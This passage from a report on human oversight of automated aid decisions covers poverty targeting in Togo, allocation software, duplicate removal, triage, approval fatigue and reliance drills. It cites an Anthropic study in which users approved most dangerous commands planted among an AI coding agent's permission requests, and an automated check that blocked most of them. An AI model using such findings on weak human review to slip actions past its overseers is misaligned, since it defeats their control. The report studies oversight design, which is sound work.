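| Proxy means test | No data | 37% |

A proxy means test estimates poverty from things an interviewer can observe or ask about, such as a household's possessions and schooling. It did best in the national simulation, but it needs a household register, which Togo did not have. Of the methods Togo could have used in its rural programme, the phone method made the fewest exclusion errors, but it still missed more than half of the people it was meant to find. High exclusion errors are not unusual. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026), a preprint on aid allocation, cites a review of 42 poverty-targeted schemes in 25 countries, all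 of which had exclusion errors of at least 44%.

The 53% probably understates the problem because it covers only phone subscribers. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone but only 33% of women did. Aiken and colleagues found that the ranking did not systematically disadvantage women among people with phones, but this does not help women without phones. The measure of poverty was also approximate, because the rural survey did not record consumption and the team used a proxy that captures about 48% of its variation.

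The phone method performed about as well in Afghanistan as in rural Togo. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, reports an Afghan trial that measured how often each method would rank a randomly chosen ultra-poor household as poorer than one that was not ultra-poor. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect method 1. Phone records scored 0.68, compared with 0.73 for a list of assets and 0.71 for measured consumption. In rural Togo, the phone method scored 0.70. The review also reports that the rural programme cut exclusion errors by 4–21% relative to geographic methods, but that range includes the national simulation. The rural reductions were 13% and 21%.

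An agency could not simply reuse the Togo model in the next crisis. When the model or the phone records were about 18 months old, the share of selected people who were poor fell by 10–14%, erasing nearly all of the model's advantage over choosing by area.

### What human selection could have changed

About 176,500 people registered successfully for the rural programme. Spending ten minutes on each would have taken about 180 officers four weeks. It would probably have improved very little, because the officers would have had the same score, voter record and phone number as the software. To do better, they would have needed to visit people at home during a pandemic, when the programme was trying to avoid face-to-face contact.

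Visits also use up money that could go to families. In *Machine learning and phone data*, the team modelled a budget of $4 million for 154,238 registrants, or about $26 each. In the national simulation, 50% of the people chosen by phone were among the poorest, compared with 63% of those chosen by a proxy means test. If those rates held in the rural programme, the phone method cost nothing, and the number of recipients stayed the same, then visits costing s dollars per registrant would get more money to the poorest only if

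0.63 × ($4,000,000 − 154,238·s) > 0.50 × $4,000,000

The break-even cost is about $5.35 a visit. If visits cost more than that, more accurate selection would leave the poorest with less money in total. With ten times the budget and the same number of registrants, the break-even cost would rise to about $53 a visit.

In *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*, Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) compared phone data with proxy means tests and community members' judgements as ways to identify poor households. An earlier version of the study describes wealth rankings and detailed surveys of 5,000 households in Bangladesh, where a programme was choosing the 22,000 poorest households for $300 transfers. Proxy means tests were the most accurate, but phone data gave better value when the budget was small relative to the number of households screened. The team estimated that phone data would be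 the best method for up to 30% of countries' social assistance programmes.

People could have done more good where the ranking had no data. Almost 69,000 subscribers tried to register but never succeeded, and those who succeeded needed four attempts on average. Many of those who failed may not have qualified anyway, but assistants in each village could have helped the others register. In November and December 2020, 27% of registrations did not match any phone record, perhaps often because the SIM card was new. A person could have assessed those applicants by other means. Someone would also have had to go and look for people with no phone, since checking the list would not reveal them.

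Officials themselves made the largest choices, which were to concentrate on 100 cantons and to put the poorest first. Aiken and colleagues point out that after a natural disaster the people who have lost the most may not be the poorest, so a model trained to find poverty could direct aid to the wrong people. People can decide what a model should look for, however large the program, as long as they can see who would gain and lose under each option.

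### A queue that rejects nobody

Nowak proposes that software that ranks households "may build a queue for human review" but may not reject anyone on its own. He applies this rule in AllotNet, a small model intended to learn how people from many cultures think scarce aid should be shared.

The training data would come from an online study in six languages. Each participant works through 27 dilemmas in which the budget is too small to help everyone. The study breaks every option down into seven moral criteria, which Nowak is keeping secret until 2030 so that they do not influence participants. AllotNet contains eight sets of weights for those criteria, each standing for a different moral outlook, and blends them according to the participant's background:

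score of an option = g₁(B₁·x) + … + g₈(B₈·x) + a small correction

Here x describes the option, each B is one outlook's set of weights, and each g is the share given to that outlook. The higher an option's score relative to the others, the higher the predicted probability that the participant will choose it.

To apply this to real families, AllotNet converts an intake questionnaire into the same seven criteria. A second model predicts how an aid package would change a household's food consumption, debts and assets. A planner then compares up to 81 packages per household and works down the list, starting with the one that meets the most weighted need per dollar, until the money runs out.

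Nowak validated the model only on synthetic people. He generated 104 million answers from an invented population with known moral preferences and checked whether the model could recover those preferences. It ranked the seven criteria in the correct order. Because Nowak gave the synthetic preferences the same form that the model assumes, this shows that the fitting procedure works when that assumption holds. It is not evidence of what real people believe. The study's only responses from real people were 206 from 12 people testing the website, and he excluded them.

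His demonstration is a good test of the rule. He gave the planner a budget of $12 million and 400,000 synthetic households, of which 272,508 could not meet their basic needs. It produced aid packages for 109,650 of these households and left the other 162,858 with nothing, although the software had rejected none of them.

Only 384 of the 1,000 households with the highest moral scores received a package. The household ranked 281st lacked 97% of what it needed but got nothing because its basic needs cost $272 a month. The household ranked 221,544th lacked less than 6% and got a package because closing its gap cost only $40. The planner counts the share of a household's need that it closes, regardless of how many people live there, so helping eight people scores the same as helping two but costs more. Large families therefore tend to get lower priority.

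If a reviewer starts at the top of the list and the money runs out at place 109,650, everyone below that place has in practice been turned down. The rule may leave them worse off than a rejection would, because a rejected family can complain or look for help elsewhere, while a family still "under review" has no decision to challenge.

Nowak acknowledges most of this. He writes that reviewers need to know what the queue is ordering, and that a programme might need an explicit fairness constraint. He also suggests using the moral score to decide who is eligible and the planner only to choose the package. On four real household surveys, with a budget that covered a quarter of the shortfall, the unrestricted planner left out 23% to 78% of households in the two worst food-security classes.

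When money is short, the rule can protect people only if someone decides where to set the cutoff for aid after seeing who falls below it and how many of them are large families. The programme should also give everyone an answer by a fixed date. Reviewers could check a random sample of cases below the cutoff as well as the cases at the top, and the programme could reserve some money for families they move up. These steps would make a person decide on refusals that would otherwise go unnoticed, though they would not increase the amount of aid.

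### Adding a household and removing one

The rule makes more sense for people already receiving aid. Nowak cites Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated calculation led the government to demand money from people who did not owe it. Aid agencies face a similar risk when software removes duplicate records.

A family may appear twice on a register because it moved between camps, because two organisations registered it, or because someone wanted a second ration. Software looks for pairs of records with similar names, birth dates, addresses or phone numbers. But many families may share a surname, and a clerk may have entered 1 January for everyone who didn't know their date of birth. Phone numbers are also a poor guide where people share phones, as is common in Togo. Novissi let several people register through one phone if each had a separate SIM card and voter ID. Software that treated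 a shared phone as proof of fraud would have removed neighbours who used the same one. The voter ID was a better check, but it excluded adults who were not registered to vote, roughly 13% of all adults by the electoral commission's count.

Suppose that each household on a register receives $50 a month, and software flags 2,000 records as duplicates, of which 1,900 really are. Removing all 2,000 automatically saves $95,000 a month in double payments and takes $5,000 from 100 real families. The total saved is much larger than the total wrongly taken, but each of those families loses all the money it was receiving, and the accounts don't distinguish them from the true duplicates.

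Human checks are practical in this case. At ten minutes a call, eight people could phone all 2,000 households in just over a week, before the next monthly payment. Any household they can't reach should stay on the list until someone has visited it.

The agency can remove a true duplicate next month instead, but the $95,000 that the delay costs would support 1,900 other families. An agency that never removes duplicates is therefore also excluding people. This is a reason to do the checks promptly, but it doesn't justify skipping them.

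| Change to the register | Who decides |
|---|---|
| Add a household for one month on a health worker's referral | Software, up to a fixed budget |
| Merge two identical records from a file that someone uploaded twice | Software, if the family's card still works |
| Flag two similar records | Software |
| Stop payments on one of them | A person, after contacting the household |
| End a temporary month of aid | A person |

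Automatic exclusions are easy to overlook when they start as temporary inclusions. For example, software may add a family for 30 days and then drop it automatically unless someone renews the entry.

### Medical triage

The distinction between adding and withholding help also applies to triage, which means sorting patients by how urgently they need care when staff cannot treat everyone at once. If a monitor detects that a patient's oxygen level is falling, software can move the patient up the list and call a nurse without asking anyone. A false alarm takes up a few minutes of the nurse's time. Moving a patient down the list is more dangerous, because staff may not look at that patient again for an hour.

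When only one bed is left, giving it to one patient means denying it to another, and a clinician has to choose. Software might estimate each patient's chance of survival, but it can't establish whether a 20% chance is too small to justify the bed, or whether a young mother should come before an older man who arrived first. Clinicians also notice things at the bedside that never reach the record, such as a patient no longer answering questions.

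After an explosion with dozens of casualties, nobody has time to discuss each case, so medical teams use short rules agreed in advance, based on signs such as whether a person can walk and how fast they are breathing. As with a flood trigger, people have already made most of the choice. But a medic applying the rules can also see the patient and depart from them, while software that reads only the recorded signs has much less information for deciding when to do so.

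### Sending people and vehicles into danger

The World Food Programme (WFP) delivers food in Sudan, South Sudan and Uganda with Sherps, amphibious trucks that can cross swamps and flooded rivers. *Loading the relief supplies*, from Germany's aerospace centre (DLR), explains that they cover the last five to 50 kilometres of a journey. In July 2026, Dawn carried an AFP report that WFP had lost many drivers and had asked DLR to make the trucks remotely controllable.

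A driver in a shipping container somewhere safe would steer the truck remotely over the most dangerous stretch. Min's *From space rovers to hunger maps* describes sensors that scan the ground ahead while the operator drives. The World Food Programme (WFP) reports that in June 2024 a team in Germany delivered food across water to an island with the driver about 500 metres away. The first field trial is planned for 2028 in Uganda. In an older Reuters story, *UN food aid deliveries by AI robots could begin next year*, a WFP official had hoped for a much earlier start.

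Armin Wedler, who coordinates the project at DLR, told AFP that the truck could be made fully autonomous but that a human has to stay in control. He explained that there are no streets or lanes to follow and that desperately hungry people sometimes swarm aid trucks, and he doubted that any autonomous system could ever handle that safely. The crowds are the stronger reason for human control, since driving software may well learn to cross rough ground. If people are blocking the way, somebody must decide whether to wait, turn back or hand out the food there, and each choice puts different people at risk.

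Remote driving removes only some of the danger. A truck with nobody on board can still hit a child, and an attack can still kill people waiting for food. Remote driving could also tempt an agency to use roads that it would never ask a driver to take, which shifts the risk from its staff to local residents. If the radio link fails, nobody is in control, so the team has to decide beforehand whether the truck should stop, go back or, if it is in the middle of a river, keep going.

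Deciding whether to make the journey is separate from steering the truck. A security officer should compare the available routes with waiting, using another means of delivery, or not going. Staff who are asked to travel need to know the risks and be free to refuse. A system that assigns drivers to the quickest route each morning doesn't inform them of the risks or give them a chance to refuse.

### What the law requires

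The EU's AI Act classifies some of these systems as high-risk. Point 5(a) of its Annex III covers AI that public authorities, or organisations acting for them, use to assess people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce or withdraw it. Point 5(d) covers emergency patient triage and is not limited to public authorities. Article 14 requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override its output and stop it. The article does not generally require them to approve every case. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

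As Nowak points out, a charity that ranks its own recipients clearly falls within point 5(a) only if it acts for a public authority. The Act applies to organisations that use AI systems if they are based in the EU or if the output is used there, so a Kenyan charity choosing households in Kenya would normally be outside it.

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Losing food aid would very probably count as such an effect. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, though consent means little when people depend on the aid and can't realistically refuse.

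Nowak argues that software which only builds a queue is the arrangement both laws provide for. That may be too optimistic. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. By the same reasoning, building a queue could be an automated decision if staff simply follow it from the top, even if a person's name is on every approval.

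The GDPR covers organisations established in the EU wherever the people in their records live, so it applies to a French charity's list of households in Chad but usually not to a Chadian charity's list. UN agencies are also exempt in practice, because the UN has immunity from legal process under a 1946 convention unless it waives it, and its specialised agencies have comparable protection under other agreements, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross. These organisations have their own data protection rules, but if a UN agency's software removes a family from a food list, the family generally can't take the agency to court. To protect such families, the ban on automatic removal has to be in the agency's own rules and in its contracts with software suppliers.

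## Making human sign-off a real decision

An agency that bans automatic removals from its food list still removes families automatically in practice if the officer who must approve each removal signs whatever the software proposes. The records would still show a name and a time beside every decision.

### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), argues that such signatures give very little protection. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input without defining it. All of them depend on people being able to tell when the algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that most of the evidence indicates they can't. Police in London who used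 live facial recognition judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. Judges in the United States often depart from risk scores, but frequently to detain people whose scores favored release.

Green also objects that a review requirement lets an agency adopt software it doesn't trust, tell the public that a person checks every case, and leave that person to take the blame. He would instead require the agency to run experiments before launch to show that its staff can oversee the particular system. The agency would then publish its reasons for using the software, and the public or an elected body could reject it. He thinks an agency should fix or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent overriding.

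He doesn't want the software to run alone either. He would rely mostly on the software when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, because too much human involvement could make the results worse. He thinks people should decide without the algorithm when it is poor and the decision needs a lot of discretion.

Green's argument is stronger against human approval than against human selection. He points out that finding mistakes in a prediction is harder than making the prediction, and the agency probably bought the software because it predicts better than its staff. A coordinator who divides scarce water is deciding who should go short, which is not a prediction. But the argument still has some force against selection. Green cites experiments in which judges, law students and members of the public gave more weight to risk when shown a risk score. Figures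 for litres per person could similarly distract a coordinator from the needs of a cholera ward.

### What reviewers do with wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures show that experience reduces the problem without removing it, though they can't be used to predict what happens in a hospital because the product was fictional and its error rate high.

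Language models cause similar trouble. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output critically. Half of them received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. They scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice. Since only half the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the difference between the averages. Nobody had to use the advice, but according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% did.

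Other results are milder. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated from tissue images whether the share of tumour cells was above 25%, then saw an AI estimate. In 560 assessments, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7%, and corrected a wrong one 29 times. The 7% is out of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, so the risk when the advice is wrong must be higher. Time pressure didn't make these changes from correct to wrong more common, but it appeared to make the errors they caused larger.

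Part of the problem may be that participants in many experiments have little reason to care. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of the nine used paid online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias tested experts on tasks from their own work. The Pakistani trial shows that professional knowledge doesn't always prevent the bias, though its patients were fictional too.

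There seem to be no comparable experiments with aid workers, and the nearest evidence comes from soldiers. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of a real targeting system. They tended to distrust its advice, especially when an attack could harm many civilians. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), US Military Academy cadets had about 60% lower odds than the general public of following wrong advice on an easy identification task. However, distrust isn't the same as good judgement, because an officer who rejects every recommendation also rejects the good ones.

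### When people do catch mistakes

Reviewers make better decisions when they can check the software's output against other information. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screen calls to a child-maltreatment hotline with the help of a risk score. Some of the scores were miscalculated, and staff were less likely to follow these than the correct ones, even though overriding a recommendation required a supervisor's approval. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* explains that the miscalculated scores used faulty data about families' earlier contact with child welfare services, and that staff could look up the correct history themselves.

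Green mentions an evaluation of this tool as an exception, and he accepts that nobody yet knows how far better design could improve oversight. The exception suggests what to design for. For example, a water officer has a fair chance of finding a stuck gauge if the screen shows that the tank level hasn't moved since dawn and gives the tap attendant's phone number.

Rejecting or correcting a recommendation must also be easy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They corrected fewer of the wrong ones when a correction took extra effort. If approval takes one click and rejection requires a form with twelve fields, reviewers are likely to approve recommendations they should reject.

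### SituationHub in Myanmar and the Palestinian territories

The most detailed account of human review in aid work comes from Data Friendly Space, the non-profit that helped run the surveys of AI use. Its GANNET SituationHub retrieves passages from a collection of documents and uses a language model to write them up as reports on a crisis. The reports are only advisory, but they can influence where aid goes. Mahanta and Johnson explain in *Beyond the algorithm* that analysts review the reports with the technical team before publication, often together with local responders.

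After the earthquake in Myanmar in March 2025, the system took in media content that turned out to be government propaganda. It looked like ordinary crisis reporting, and the software could not distinguish the two. The Myanmar Information Management Unit, an information service for aid organisations there, found it in a manual review, and Data Friendly Space's staff excluded it from the analysis for decision-makers. In another error, the system cited a UNICEF appeal for Myanmar but took the information from a similar document about Cameroon, because the file had been mistagged.

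The system's early reports on the Occupied Palestinian Territories repeated politically loaded wording from their sources. The system also kept combining its analysis of Gaza and the West Bank, which hid how severe conditions in Gaza were and misrepresented the West Bank's needs. Analysts edited the wording by hand before publication, and the technical team changed the system's instructions and sources. Editing could not fix the combined analysis, so the team reconfigured the system to analyse each governorate (a local administrative area) separately.

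In both places the reviewers needed to know the country as well as the text, because an editor checking a merged report sentence by sentence could have found that each one matched its source and passed them all. The timing of the review also matters. Data Friendly Space's *GANNET SituationHub*, a product page, lists expert review before the AI analysis and the writing of the report. That review can't catch an error that the analysis introduces, but the check before publication can.

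Mahanta and Johnson conclude that combining people and AI works. Their cases show that review can catch serious errors, but they don't say how many reports the analysts checked or how many errors reached readers. The article is also the organisation's own account. It shows a weakness in the system's earlier safeguard, since the propaganda got in even though people were supposed to vet every source.

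### Four hundred approvals a day

Suppose an agency sends all 400 of its daily recommendations to one duty officer, and each takes three minutes to check properly. Checking them all would take 20 hours. In an eight-hour shift without breaks, the officer can either check 160 properly and leave 240 for tomorrow, when another 400 arrive, or clear all 400 by spending 72 seconds on each. The software will record 400 human approvals either way, though in the first case many will come too late to be useful.

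Adding staff helps, but covering 20 hours of checking a day takes at least three people, seven days a week, and even they would tire. Claude Code, a software-writing agent made by the AI company Anthropic, used to ask permission by default before running commands. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. In a test with 1,053 paid participants, Anthropic replaced one request in each session with a plainly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of participants refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. At 72 seconds per check, the duty officer would reach 50 in an hour.

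Anthropic published these results to justify asking users less often. The testers weren't risking their own work, so real users may be more careful. Anthropic's alternative, an automated check, blocked 89% of the same commands. An aid agency can learn little about food lists from that comparison, because a dangerous computer command is much easier to recognise from its text than a real family that looks like a duplicate. Even so, the fall from 17% to 5% fits what Anthropic elsewhere calls "approval fatigue".

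When the same program presented whole plans for approval, users rejected 39% of them. People may look harder at a few important choices than at many small ones. Plans may also be wrong more often, or users may have opinions about them, so the two rates don't measure attention alone.

Removing trivial approvals can help an officer catch more of the serious errors. Suppose 20 of the invented 400 daily recommendations are serious, such as removals from a food list, and 5% of those are wrong. The other 380 are tablet orders and reminder texts, of which 2% are wrong. Over ten days that makes ten serious errors and 76 small ones. An officer who skims everything and catches 10% of the errors finds one serious error and about eight small ones. If the officer instead reviews only the serious cases, spending 15 minutes on each and catching 60% of the errors in them, they find six serious errors and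 no small ones. This takes five hours a day, and in the remaining three the officer could check a random 60 of the routine actions after the fact.

The agency lets through eight wrong tablet orders that the officer would have caught, to find five more families whom the software would have wrongly removed. This is worthwhile only if the routine actions would pass the review formula's test for running unattended, and if a manager doesn't treat the shorter queue as a reason to halve the officer's post. The International Rescue Committee has moved in this direction with its Signpost assistant. Staff at first had to review every answer, and the organization then set out to build agents that reply directly only where they have proved reliable.

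### A screen for dividing water

With fewer requests to handle, a person has time to choose. Suppose three sites need 27 truckloads of water tomorrow and the contractor can deliver only 18. Each load is 10,000 litres. North has 8,000 people, East 6,000 and South 4,000. The screen could open with this table, in litres per person:

| Option | North | East | South | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
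| Repeat today's split: 10, 5 and 3 loads | 12.5 | 8.3 | 7.5 | South and East stay near survival level |
| Equal shares: 8, 6 and 4 loads | 10 | 10 | 10 | North loses a fifth of today's water |
| East first: 6, 9 and 3 loads | 7.5 | 15 | 7.5 | North loses two-fifths; South gains nothing |
| Another plan | | | | The coordinator fills this in |

A coordinator who saw only the two new plans, without the status quo, might not notice that South is already at 7.5 litres.

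Below the table, the coordinator needs a few facts that could change the choice:

- Age of the data: staff counted North two days ago and South five days ago, but East three weeks ago.
- Uncertainty: new arrivals may have brought East to 7,500 people. Equal shares would then give East 8 litres each, and "East first" would give 12.
- What is missing: East's clinic has reported two suspected cholera cases, and the test results are due at noon tomorrow.
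- Time left: it is nine in the evening, and the contractor needs the order by four in the morning.
- Reason: one sentence, which the coordinator must write for any option, including the status quo.

Seven hours is enough time to phone the clinic and ask someone in East how many families have arrived. The coordinator might then record the reason as "East first for one day, suspected cholera, no other source; review at noon". Unlike "Approved as recommended", this gives the next coordinator something specific to disagree with.

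An explanation from the software is less useful than these facts. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In the Israeli experiments, explanations made personnel evaluate advice more thoughtfully, so the effect probably depends on what the explanation contains. Knowing the age of East's head count gives the coordinator a reason to call, while a fluent paragraph in favour of the third option mostly makes that option harder to reject.

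### Whether to show the machine's choice first

If the software recommends one option, the agency has to decide whether the coordinator should see that recommendation before making a choice. The best argument for showing it first comes from Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Seventy clinicians worked through written cases with a customised GPT-4. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%, those who gave their own first scored 82%, and clinicians without AI scored 75%. The difference between the first two groups could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 percentage points higher than those who gave their own first.

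The AI in that trial scored about as well alone as either group did with it, so accepting its answer was usually right. The trial is therefore weak evidence about a system that is wrong more often. The AI's second opinion also wasn't very independent. When the clinician went first, the AI's list contained all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first, which suggests it was partly repeating the clinician's answers.

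Other studies favour holding the recommendation back. Green cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing its recommendation. *Beyond Recommender* (2024) compared an AI that recommends an answer, one that only supplies analysis, and one that argues against the person's view. People agreed most with the recommender, whether it performed well or poorly. The arguing version reduced over-reliance but made people reject more good advice.

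Another possibility is to warn people about likely errors. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors received ChatGPT-5.1 recommendations, half of which contained deliberate errors. Some doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light based on ratings by three other models, and they scored 7.6 points higher than the rest. This could help with a claim that has a right answer, like whether two records describe one family, but it can't rate the accuracy of putting East before South, which is a choice about priorities.

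For the water decision, the coordinator should therefore choose before seeing the software's recommendation. The software should generate that recommendation before it receives the coordinator's choice, so that it can't copy the choice. In Everett and colleagues' trial, going first took clinicians about a minute longer per case, a short delay when seven hours remain. Showing the recommendation first makes more sense when the question is factual, the system has a good record and seconds count.

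A screen's layout can also favor one option when the software makes no recommendation. *Beyond Recommendations* (2024), a small study of pilots choosing where to divert a flight, tested one version of a system that made no recommendation but marked slightly wet runways in red. The researchers thought this could still have biased the pilots. A water screen that lists one option at the top in green has much the same effect as recommending it.

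### Who may refuse, and what they know

The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's guide advises agencies to match the reviewer to the decision, make overriding easy and record every override. How easy overriding is depends partly on rank. If a junior officer can approve a removal alone but needs a supervisor to refuse one, approving is quicker. The hotline staff managed to refuse under such a rule, but an agency shouldn't count on that. Approving and refusing should require the same signature and a one-sentence explanation, and a refusal should stop the action at once, even if a manager later disagrees.

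The reviewer also needs local knowledge or a quick way to get it. An officer in the capital may not know that two women with the same name and birth year are cousins, but the camp's registration clerk might. However, people with local knowledge may also share local prejudices. *Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* describes experiments in which people overrode an algorithm when other evidence contradicted it, but selectively followed its advice when it matched ethnic stereotypes. Agencies should compare approvals and refusals across groups and have a second person from outside the community review a sample of the decisions.

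### Override rates and planted errors

Managers often want to know the override rate, which is how often reviewers reject the software's recommendations. Green notes that some European guidance treats very frequent agreement as a sign that the decision is really automated. But the override rate alone can't show whether it is. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and an officer rejects 30. The officer may have caught all 20 errors and blocked ten good recommendations, or missed every error and blocked 30 good ones. The override rate is 3% in both cases. A target for overrides would make things worse, because the easiest way to meet it is to reject a few recommendations at random.

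Planted errors are a more direct test. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) proposes exercises that test whether people recognise mistakes in AI advice. An aid agency could occasionally put an invented family in the removal queue with a record that plainly shows it is not a duplicate. The software must be unable to carry out the planted request, even if the officer approves it, and someone has to withdraw it afterwards.

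If officers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%. Even this rough estimate is far better than guessing the figure that goes into the review formula. The planted errors should resemble real ones and be rare enough that nobody starts hunting for them. Staff should know that errors are sometimes planted, and managers shouldn't plant them during an emergency or discipline anyone for a single miss. A low catch rate across the team usually means that the queue is too long or the screen is poor.

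### When nobody answers

Phones run out of battery and officers fall asleep, so every request needs a deadline, a deputy and a default outcome agreed in advance. For the water decision, the request might go to a deputy at eleven and to the head of office at one. If nobody has answered by four, the trucks deliver equal shares.

Silence should never count as approval of an action that requires a human choice. A veto period lets an action go ahead unless someone objects, so it suits only actions that could safely run unattended. Waiting for an answer before doing anything isn't always safe either, because temporary food aid due for renewal would end. A better default is to continue people's existing help and avoid exposing anyone to new danger.

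| Unanswered request | What happens at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Remove a household as a duplicate | It stays on the list |
| Renew a household's temporary aid | The aid continues for another month |
| Divide a water shortage among sites | Equal shares per person, for one day |
| Use a road that nobody has listed as open | The convoy waits |
| Send names to another organisation | The names stay where they are |

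Under these defaults, keeping a true duplicate for another month wastes $50, and a waiting convoy may be carrying food that people need. If a delay could kill someone, the agency needs either an officer on duty with a working phone or an action that people have approved in advance, such as sending flood money that would otherwise arrive too late.

When nobody answers, the record should read "no answer", never "approved", and list everyone the system tried to reach. A missed answer should also trigger a call to a senior manager the same morning. If the equal-shares rule runs for three nights because nobody picked up, East could go short during a cholera outbreak under a plan that people had agreed to for one day.

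## Limiting, testing and withdrawing unattended execution

Even if an evening water order meets every condition described so far, automating it on the day the software arrives can be wrong, because nobody has yet seen the system work at that site. Staff should hand the order over to the software in stages and, before each stage, write down what result would let them move to the next.

### Handing over in stages

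At first the system runs alongside the staff and cannot act. In the invented settlement with five tanks and 20,000 people, it calculates the next day's loads at eight each evening and stores the figure where the engineer can't see it, while she places her own order. A day later, somebody compares both figures with what the settlement needed. The engineer's order alone is a poor standard because she makes mistakes too. If she ordered 30 loads and two remained in the tanks, 28 would have been enough, and a system that proposed 26 was two short. If the tanks ran dry early, nobody knows how much more people would have drawn, so the day can't count as a success for either.

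Staff have to agree beforehand what counts as an error, for example an order more than two loads away from the day's need. Otherwise people tend to excuse each odd result. Staff also need to check whatever the engineer and the system both rely on. If both use the same outdated population figure, they will agree every evening and both be wrong, so somebody should count users at a tap or two each week.

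The next stage is a veto period, in which the order appears at eight and goes to the contractor at ten unless someone stops it. This is already unattended execution, so the evidence has to be in hand before it starts. The veto period newly tests everything after the calculation: whether the message arrives, whether the contractor reads "28" as loads, and whether the trucks come. An engineer should open every order during these weeks and record that she did. Starting with one tank is sensible because a fault would then affect 4,000 people instead of 20,000.

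In the last stage, orders go out within their operating limits, and staff later check a random sample plus every order that hit a limit. With random sampling, staff will usually find a fault that affects many orders much sooner than one that affects few. Suppose a programme's stores place 200 tablet orders a month and staff check 20 at random. If a fault makes one order in ten wrong, the chance of at least one bad order in the sample is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If it affects one order in fifty, the chance is 33%, and after three months there is still a 30% chance that staff have not seen a bad order.

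*A Governance Framework for Humanitarians using AI* (McElhinney, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), the main SAFE AI document, recommends such spot checks partly because systems can do better in controlled tests than in live use, and suppliers have a reason to look good while a customer is assessing them. It also warns that "absence of incidents is not evidence of safe operation". An error log may be empty only because nobody checked for errors.

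Formal testing by outsiders is expensive. SAFE AI's *Tools and Guidance* quotes an industry estimate of £100,000 to £150,000 for one thorough six-week engagement. If an engineer's evening check costs $8, a year of checks costs $2,920, so the savings from automating one settlement's water order would not cover the test. Running the system alongside staff costs much less, because the engineer is already placing the orders. For agencies with little money, SAFE AI suggests combining the supplier's test results with the agency's own sample tests and a review by another agency or a university.

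### How many correct orders are enough

The rule of thumb that n clean cases support an error rate below 3/n comes from a short calculation. If each order has the same chance p of being wrong, and the result of one order has no bearing on the next, the chance of n correct orders in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

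(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

| Clean orders | Supports an error rate | At one order a day | At 200 orders a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | below 6% | 7 weeks | 1 week |
| 300 | below 1% | 10 months | 6 weeks |
| 3,000 | below 0.1% | 8 years | 15 months |

If the true error rate were above 1%, a run of 300 cases without an error would be unlikely. The true rate may be far lower. Whether an error rate of up to 1% is acceptable depends on how much harm each error does and how many cases the system handles. A system that places 10,000 orders a year at an error rate of 1% gets 100 of them wrong.

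A single error raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so a team that finds one needs roughly 475 orders instead of 300 to support "below 1%". Fixing the fault creates a different system, so the team cannot simply strike the bad order from the record and go on counting from 299. The earlier orders count for the new version only if staff run them through it and the results are still right.

The calculation also assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker catches only 60% of errors, the upper bound on the error rate after 300 apparently clean orders is 3/(0.6 × 300), or about 1.7%.

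### One dry season

Suppose the system runs alongside staff through a dry season of 150 evenings, proposing a quantity for each of the five tanks every evening. If all 750 orders turn out to be right, the formula gives an upper bound of 0.4% on the error rate.

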